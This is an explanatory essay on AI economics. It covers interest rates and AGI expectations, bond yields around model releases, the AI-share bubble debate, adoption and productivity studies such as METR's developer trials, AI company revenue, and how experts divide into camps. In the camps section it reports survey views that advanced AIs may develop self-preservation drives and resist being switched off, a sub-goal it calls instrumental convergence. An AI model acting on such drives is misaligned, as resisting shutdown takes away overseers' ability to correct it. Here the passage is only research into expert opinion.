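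Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that real long-term rates rose by about one percentage point during 2026. A rise of that size on a 30-year bond could mean that investors have begun to see a 26% chance of extinction or unlimited abundance before the bond matures. It could also come from heavier government borrowing, or from AI companies' demand for money to build data centres, which requires no belief in AGI.

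### Replies to the interest-rate argument

Low interest rates may reflect uncertainty rather than low expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculated how much growth would justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. They found that to justify it, productivity in the AI sector must jump by a factor of about 2.7, and that further jumps may follow. Expected long-term growth in their model is about 7% a year, yet the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the possible outcomes vary so widely. They assume that the companies' investments are worth making. If the companies are overbuilding, 7% is too high, but the model still shows that high expected growth and low rates can coexist.

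The people who set bond prices may also not be the people who gain from AI. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. Wealth moves towards owners of risky assets, and people who depend on wages hold on to safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that prices reflect investors in proportion to their wealth, so the newly rich would have the most influence on them, and that growth above 30% could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. The second argument is doubtful, because the economists surveyed by Karger's team expected rapid AI progress to cut labour's share of output sharply, and wage earners don't necessarily do well when the whole economy grows.

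A year earlier, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had argued that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In that model, people race to build wealth while they can still earn wages, because wealth will determine their share of what AI produces. Blockworks, a financial news outlet, pointed out that the two papers reach opposite conclusions. Both are based on the same worry about who will own the machines, so the effect on rates depends on modelling choices that nobody has yet been able to test.

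Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. An extra dollar will matter less to people if growth mostly gives them more of what they already have, but they may want to save more if it brings new products they need to save for, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life.

The extinction half of the argument depends on people spending their savings when they expect disaster. Many may save anyway, since their savings will matter only if they survive. Investors who think the market is wrong also can't easily correct it, because they profit from betting on higher interest rates only if other investors come to agree with them before the disaster, which may take years.

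### Bond yields around AI releases

Studying how rates change around AI news avoids some of these problems, because most other influences on rates stay about the same over a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields on US government bonds around the release of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until the government repays. The yield falls when investors bid up the bond's price.

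Long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus's main AGI question. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median date moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. To test whether the falls were due to chance, they drew random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. The table lists the p-values, which measure how often random dates would produce a change at least as extreme, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

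| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 17 read as good news | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 13 read as bad news | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The result for good news is fairly robust. Removing any single release hardly changed it, and neither did controlling for economic surprises, share price volatility and the tone of the news. In a second test, which allows releases by different companies to influence one another, the fall was still significant in the shorter window (p = 0.03) but not in the longer one (p = 0.12).

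The main weakness is that 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. Every trading day that year fell within 30 trading days of a release, leaving no ordinary days for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi have to assume that the effects of overlapping releases simply add up.

### Why did yields fall?

Under the standard formula, news of AI progress should raise bond yields, whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction, but yields fell. If the simplest model is right, each AI release led investors to expect slower growth or to think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely.

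Andrews and Farboodi calculate the size of these changes, and neither is believable. If the whole effect came from growth, the 30 releases together would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, when economists expect the US economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year. If it all came from extreme outcomes, their yearly probability would have fallen by about 2.9 points. Investors must then have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which compounds to at least a 59% chance of extinction or abundance within 30 years. Such a high probability is hard to reconcile with the low real rates of 2022.

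Other explanations allow yields to fall while growth expectations rise:

- As in Maresca's later model, AI may enrich shareholders and harm the people who hold safe bonds.
- Wealthy people save more of what they gain, so an AI boom may create a large pool of savings that needs somewhere safe to go.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer.

The first two explanations would be more convincing if shares had risen around the same releases, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia moved no more than they did around random dates. Shares are volatile, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private during this period, so gains to their owners would not show up in either price. The safer-debt explanation has a similar problem, because the cost of insuring against a US government default did not clearly change either.

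Another puzzle is that yields did not rise after bad news. The "bad" releases may not have been bad news overall, because the Metaculus forecast of human-level AI by 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open models, which anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama. Fifteen trading days after the 24 closed releases in the sample, 30-year yields had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points. They had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points after the 23 open releases, although some tests could not clearly distinguish this rise from chance. For all 47 releases together, the change was close to zero.

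This makes it hard to read the falling yields as investors' judgment about AGI, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains, or that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. The two samples differ, and Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two makers of open models. Investors seem to respond to AI releases, but nobody can yet use that response to estimate when AGI will arrive.

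### The case for a bubble in AI shares

Share prices are an even worse guide to timelines. Faster growth raises future profits, but Chow and colleagues point out that it also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Fear of extinction would push them down. High share prices therefore mainly reflect what investors expect companies to earn, which may or may not be reasonable.

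The investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma looks for four excesses in a bubble: prices, investment, ownership and debt. There is some evidence for each.

The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), a common measure of how expensive shares are, divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, reports that the ratio for large US companies was close to its historical peak in August 2026. *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that analysts also expected earnings to grow by 20.2% a year, above the peak of 18.6% in 2000. Since 1985, analysts have predicted growth of 13% a year on average, while actual growth has been about 7%. If earnings grow by 7% a year over the next five years, they will end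 up 44% below the forecast.

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital spending at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecoms boom in the late 1990s. Their figure is somewhat too high, because it compares worldwide spending with the American economy alone.

Foreign investors bought about 1% of all US shares in the year before December 2025, and small investors were also buying heavily. Euro area households hold around €440 billion in US technology shares, mostly through funds, and some may not realise how concentrated their savings are.

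Oracle announced $50 billion of financing in February 2026 for its data centres. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Microsoft will owe these payments whether or not customers want the capacity, as it would with a loan.

Critics also doubt some of the reported profits. In a *circular deal*, a supplier finances its own customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales even if the AI company has no paying customers. Profits also depend on how long chips stay useful. A company that spends $120 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of $20 billion a year. If newer chips make them obsolete after three years, the true cost is $40 billion a year, and the company has been overstating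 its profits by $20 billion a year.

### The case against, and Lamont's test

The largest technology companies in 2026 earn enormous profits, unlike many of the internet companies of 1999. CAPE also makes shares look more expensive when profits have grown quickly, because it averages in the lower earnings of earlier years. Data centre capacity seems scarce, and customers have reserved some of it years ahead. Wachter and Wachter cite commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of computing based on Amazon's chips. But the value of such contracts depends on whether the customers can pay, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still making operating losses in the third quarter of 2026.

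The best-known case against a bubble was *We are Not in an AI Bubble* by Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor. It gave four signs of a bubble: very high prices, a widespread belief that shares are overpriced but will keep rising, new investors rushing in, and companies selling large amounts of new stock. In late 2025, Lamont thought the first sign was plausibly present and the second and third clearly were. The fourth was absent, since US companies were still buying back more shares than they issued. He gave this sign extra weight because it is easy to measure.

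Lamont reasons that executives know their own companies best, so they sell shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is too low. Their actions are more informative than their words, since nearly every chief executive claims that the company's shares are cheap. In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, he concedes that many other things also affect share sales, so the sales don't reveal exactly what an executive thinks. In Acadian Asset Management's *Straight talk about circular deals in AI*, he says that circular deals would worry him only if they led to share sales to outsiders, heavy or hidden debt, or misleading accounts.

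Lamont has since changed his mind. In June 2026 he warned that share returns had become as uneven as in the dot-com bubble, but did not say there was a bubble. In November he put the chance that the US market was already in an AI bubble at 70%. He explains in Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* that companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of stock in the year to 12 November, or 3.1% of the market's value. The figures Lichtenberg reports show that this total depends heavily on one company.

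| Companies | Net shares issued, year to 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | $2.2 trillion |
| The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies | $276 billion |
| All other US companies | about −$84 billion |

The last row is the total minus the other two rows. It means most of the market was still, on balance, buying back its own shares.

The SpaceX figure also exaggerates how much insiders sold. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, even though the owners usually keep most of their shares. In May, Goldman Sachs expected all new listings in 2026 to raise a total of $225 billion, about a tenth of what Lamont counts for SpaceX alone. Lamont calls the SpaceX question "tough" and says one company is not a wave of issuance. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or roughly 0.25% of the market's value.

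His November figures also don't match his earlier ones. In late 2025 he put net issuance at −0.9% of market value, or nearly $600 billion of buybacks. The later calculation gives net buybacks of only $69 billion for the same period. He may have changed his data or method, so the size of the swing from −0.9% to 3.1% is uncertain. The change of direction is better supported, because International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026) reports the same reversal in Federal Reserve data. The article also reports a warning from the investment firm GMO that US shares could fall by 20%.

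Even a real wave of share sales might not mean that executives think their shares are overpriced. Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares to pay for AI. Lamont said companies could be selling both because prices were high and because they needed money for data centres. *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now* (Ma, 2026) offers a more positive explanation, that companies tend to issue shares when earnings are growing well and investors are keen to buy. Share sales are also a poor guide to when a crash will come, because net issuance was positive for much of the 1990s, years before the crash.

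Lamont named a successful share sale by Anthropic as one of three conditions that would make him certain of a bubble. The sale went ahead the day after his interview appeared, and the shares closed 17% higher, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026). Another condition was that smaller companies go public at a rate of about five a week. The Anthropic sale should push his measure above its 2021 peak, but it won't show whether share selling has spread beyond a few very large companies.

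### A crash from reasonable prices

Andersson and colleagues, European Central Bank economists giving their own views rather than the bank's, think a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. They base this on research into earlier technologies. When a technology is new, nobody knows how productive it will become. Investors reasonably pay high prices because they can lose only what they put in but might gain many times as much. Each company is also a small part of the economy, so investors can spread the risk by owning other things.

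If the technology succeeds, this protection disappears. Once most businesses rely on AI, a serious problem with it would hurt nearly all of them at once, and investors will want a higher return for taking that risk. Share prices can then fall even though profits are rising. A simple valuation formula shows how:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − dividend growth)

A share with a $1 dividend, a required return of 6% and dividend growth of 3% is worth $33.33. If AI raises the dividend to $1.20 but investors now require 8%, the price falls 28% to $1.20 / (0.08 - 0.03) = $24, even though the company is earning more.

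Andersson and colleagues also describe the more familiar explanation, in which overconfident investors push prices too high and then lose confidence. Prices eventually fall under both explanations, but neither can be used to predict when. Prices could first rise so much that they would still be above today's level after the fall.

Their examples are railways, electricity and radio, and the internet, which are all famous partly because their shares crashed. A fair test would also include important technologies whose shares never crashed. Stambaugh's objection also applies to the rational explanation, since investors who foresaw a large fall would already have sold. A fall can still be the most likely outcome when the price is fair, as with the imaginary AI company, but then shareholders have no clear reason to sell because of the warning.

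Regulators have to prepare for a crash whether or not share prices are fair. Andersson and colleagues worry that in a crash investors would withdraw money from funds, forcing the funds to sell shares and push prices down further. They are more worried than Furman about how a fall in AI shares would affect the rest of the economy, because they think governments and central banks have less room to respond than they did after the dot-com crash.

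## Studies of adoption, productivity and revenue

Whether AI shares are worth their price depends partly on how much customers will pay for AI once they know what it does for them. The best-known statistic on the subject is that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a summer 2025 report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA initiative. Technology shares fell shortly after its publication, and many people blamed the report.

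### Where "95% of pilots fail" came from

NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated how far organisations had got with general chatbots such as ChatGPT and with AI tools built for a specific task. The last column of the table shows the share that succeeded divided by the share that ran a pilot.

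| | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Succeeded | Success rate of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% figure covers all organisations except the 5% that succeeded with task-specific tools, so it includes the 80% that never piloted one. By the report's figures, 75% of organisations that tried such a tool failed, compared with 20% of those that tried a chatbot.

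An organisation counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone an hour a week might not qualify, because the difference would not show in the accounts. The sample was also far from random, and so small that five per cent of its 52 organisations is two or three.

The meaning of the 95% figure changed as people repeated it. NANDA's summary claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return", although many of them were using chatbots successfully. The headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) was that 95% of pilots "are failing". Her article, as quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report*, describes the successful 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration", a much higher bar than a noticeable effect on productivity. It also gives the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Three days later, another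 article in Fortune (2025) pointed out that investors had taken NANDA's report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the research had found.

### What executives and workers report

Later surveys with much better samples also found that few companies could see a return. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, and roughly 70% of the firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. If the nine in ten include firms that hadn't adopted AI, about one adopter in seven (10 ÷ 70) had seen an effect.

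Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These predictions are consistent, since producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. They are also modest, with productivity rising by less than half a percentage point a year. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

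Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a special set of questions in the same survey, puts it at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025.

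| Source | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US firms using AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | US workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| NBER | Firms in four countries that have adopted AI | about 70% |

Most American firms are tiny, so a simple count of firms mainly describes small businesses. Weighting by employment gives large firms more influence, but the resulting 32% is the share of workers whose firm uses AI somewhere, not the share who use it themselves. If the Census and worker surveys covered the same people, at least 9% of workers (41 − 32) would be using AI at firms that say they don't use it. That is plausible, since NANDA's researchers found workers using personal chatbot accounts at over 90% of the companies in their sample, while only 40% had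 bought an official subscription.

Comparisons over time also need care because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in late 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and then asked about use in "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write job adverts would count as a user under the new wording but probably not under the old one. Adoption had already grown by 68% in the year to September, before the change, so the growth in 2025 was real. Growth seems to have slowed in early 2026. Firms surveyed around the turn of the year expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, but by early May it was still no higher than 20%.

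Workers who use AI generally believe it saves them time. In late 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, found that users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours. A firm might not notice such a saving, particularly if employees spent the time on extra checking or longer breaks. Workers may also have misjudged how much time they saved.

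### METR's trials with software developers

METR tested this in 2025 by timing people with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For nearly all of them, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

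S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time and +100% that it doubled it. Because chance decided which tasks allowed AI, the two sets should have been about equally hard, and any large difference in time was probably due to AI.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
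| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points even though they had just done the work, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown itself is weaker evidence about AI in general. Its confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, and the setting was unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and their developers knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. In two earlier experiments with artificial tasks, AI cut the time by 21% and 56%, but the second task was to write a very basic web server, which had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. Becker and colleagues warned that the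 result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that future models would fail to speed up the same developers.

One participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks.

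| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes their estimate as essentially unchanged, perhaps because the two figures look alike without their signs. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance could account for either speed-up. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), put the time saving at 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

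METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if AI saved a developer 5% of the time on 60% of their work and 50% on the other 40%, the true saving would be 23%, but the trial would show 5% if they submitted only the first kind of task. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

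### Productivity evidence from 2026

With the trial compromised, METR (2026) instead surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The difference matters because AI makes some unimportant tasks very quick. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

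Even the lower figures are doubtful. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Records of finished work avoid errors in self-assessment, but they mostly measure quantity. Epoch AI examined the public code behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Some of that code may not have been worth writing by hand, so the engineers' productivity probably rose by less than their output. The software company Faros AI followed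 22,000 developers at many companies. According to *Vibe Coding*, individual developers were still producing more in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. A company's developers could therefore write code faster without delivering working software any sooner.

The largest effects in 2026 may be inside the companies that make AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration.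 AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the limit to well-defined tasks. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### What customers pay

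Sales figures don't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved, and customers who keep paying for AI must expect it to be worth the price. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times that of a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. So many customers probably aren't paying for something useless, but some may be paying for experiments that they will later abandon, which bring in revenue until they end.

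In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. He asked whether Anthropic could keep this up once it made most of the industry's sales. Tenfold annual growth requires 78% a quarter. Anthropic grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the latter rate compounds to a little under fivefold a year. That is still faster than the rate Todd estimated for OpenAI, but another slowdown of the same size would put Anthropic well below it.

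Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third. The company blames the loss mainly on computing that it bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also cites $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out those charges and pay in shares, was 15%, down from 19%. Pay in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted margin makes the business look more profitable than it is. Long contracts could increase profits later by making computing cheaper, but Anthropic will owe the money even if demand is lower than expected.

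Customers have begun to bargain over prices. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but would have grown by about $6 billion without the discounts and price cuts it disclosed. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have prompted these reductions. As prices fall, a customer with a fixed AI budget can use more AI every month. If prices fall by 30% and usage rises by 30%, spending falls by 9% (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91). OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn could therefore mean that customers were capping their budgets, switching to competitors or paying less for the same work, and each would have different consequences for the industry.

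Sales at the hyperscalers are harder to use as evidence because the companies combine AI sales with the rest of their cloud sales. Adding their AI revenue to the model makers' revenue would also count some money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on a hyperscaler's computers, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but the law firm has spent only $100.

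AI companies' sales can grow rapidly while nine in ten executives see no effect. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, and much of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained two dollars for every dollar they paid, a typical firm would have trouble finding the gain in its accounts. The spending is probably also uneven, since 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI, about three times the share among all firms.

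### Overhyped or early in adoption

People who think AI is overhyped can point out that most firms' productivity has not changed after three years of use, that METR measured a slowdown where experts had predicted a large speed-up, and that bugs are growing faster than output. People who think adoption is at an early stage can reply that fewer than a fifth of US firms use AI, that 57% of those use it in three or fewer business functions, and that METR's returning developers became faster within a year. The two groups largely agree about the present but disagree about what comes next, and both can be right. The experts who forecast a 38% time saving in METR's first trial were wrong about the tools of early 2025, even if later tools turn out to be much better.

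The executives expected productivity to rise 1.4% within three years, so a repeat survey of the same firms around the end of 2028 would be a fairly clear test of that forecast. If nine in ten still reported no effect, it would be much harder to argue that the gains were only delayed, though not impossible, since electricity took decades to raise productivity.

Comparing firms by how long they have used AI could give an answer sooner. If the problem is slow learning, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should be gaining more each year than they did at first, and should be extending it from three functions to six or seven. If the tools are less useful than their makers claim, the gains should level off and some firms should stop using them. Early adopters tend to be larger and better managed, so researchers would need to compare each firm with its own past as well as with firms that adopted later.

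Data on sales to long-standing customers would also help, because total revenue can grow for years on new customers who are trying AI for the first time. Analysts could track customers who signed up two years earlier to see whether people who know the product well want more of it. They would need to look at usage as well as spending, because prices are falling and customers can use more without spending more.

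The most direct evidence would come from experiments that follow whole teams for months and measure how much working software they produce and how long it takes, including review and repairs. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI on either all tasks or none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more developers to refuse to take part. If AI keeps improving, it may soon be impossible to find enough skilled people willing to work without it.

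## How the positions group into camps

A *camp* is a group of people who tend to give similar answers to several questions. If experts divided into believers, who expect AGI soon and think AI shares are worth buying, and sceptics, who doubt both, you could make a good guess at someone's view of share prices from when they expect AGI. Several researchers have sorted the experts into groups, but none of their groupings covers revenue or share prices.

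### A survey that found two outlooks

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field identified two outlooks in their answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

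Field found these outlooks by checking which answers went together, linking two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 would rarely arise by chance in a sample of this size, but it is weak, since one answer then accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Field did not test whether the respondents form two groups or are spread between the two outlooks.

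| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 1.07 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 1.03 |

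The respondents did not gather at opposite extremes on any of the nine statements. An even spread over the five options would give a standard deviation of about 1.4, and a split with half choosing 1 and half choosing 5 would give 2. All nine statements fall below the lower figure, although there could still be milder groups around 2 and 4.

A few safety researchers may also account for some of the correlations. Every average for this group is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Academics and industry staff differed much less from each other, so the correlations would be worth recalculating without the safety researchers.

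Field suggests that many experts doubt the risks because they don't know the research. Only 21% of survey respondents were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but that may be because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that doubters just haven't heard the arguments.

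The survey's "timelines" are easy to misread because Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also makes his result sound firmer than it is by describing it as evidence of "two polarized camps" among AI experts.

### Groupings based on published arguments

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, use people's writings to separate "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt it. They count Kurzweil and Altman among the strong transformationalists, who consider the change inevitable, and Bostrom among the weak ones, who consider it likely. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but expect progress to level off. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

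They trace the dispute to three questions that science can't currently settle: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead people can forecast, and whether progress will be exponential, steady or stagnant. Positions on the third differ more in degree than in kind. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fits S-shaped curves to trends that Kurzweil treats as exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten. Modis's method has also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 92%.

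*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts experts by what they expect from superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In the dominance doctrine, whoever builds it first gains overwhelming power over everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it and probably dies out. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work but leaves economies and states recognisable.

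People who hold the first two doctrines agree that progress will be fast and differ mainly over whether anyone can control the result. The replacement doctrine covers the remaining positions, including those of LeCun, who expects slow progress and gives extinction a 0% chance, and of Altman and Amodei, whose essays foresee AI doing most jobs. Amodei also puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and some of his arguments about competition with China fit the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues concede that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge between them. Because one person can fit all three groups, the doctrines are more useful for sorting arguments than for sorting people into camps.

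In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. "Technological determinists" score high on the first and low on the second. They include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who all believe that superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. People with the opposite scores treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

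Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner of their chart that scores high on both, which they call sparsely populated. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials would limit what AI can do for patients, and ask how to speed up the trials. The chart rests on their own judgment, and they drew it to announce a research organisation that will work in the "missing" corner. Many economists seem to belong in that corner, though. Karger's respondents assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030, but still expected slow adoption to hold growth to about 3.5%. The determinist label also fits some of its targets badly. Kapoor and colleagues link to an essay by Amodei as an example, but it lists laws, human habits and the slow pace of experiments among the limits on what AI can achieve.

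### A grid of timelines and prices

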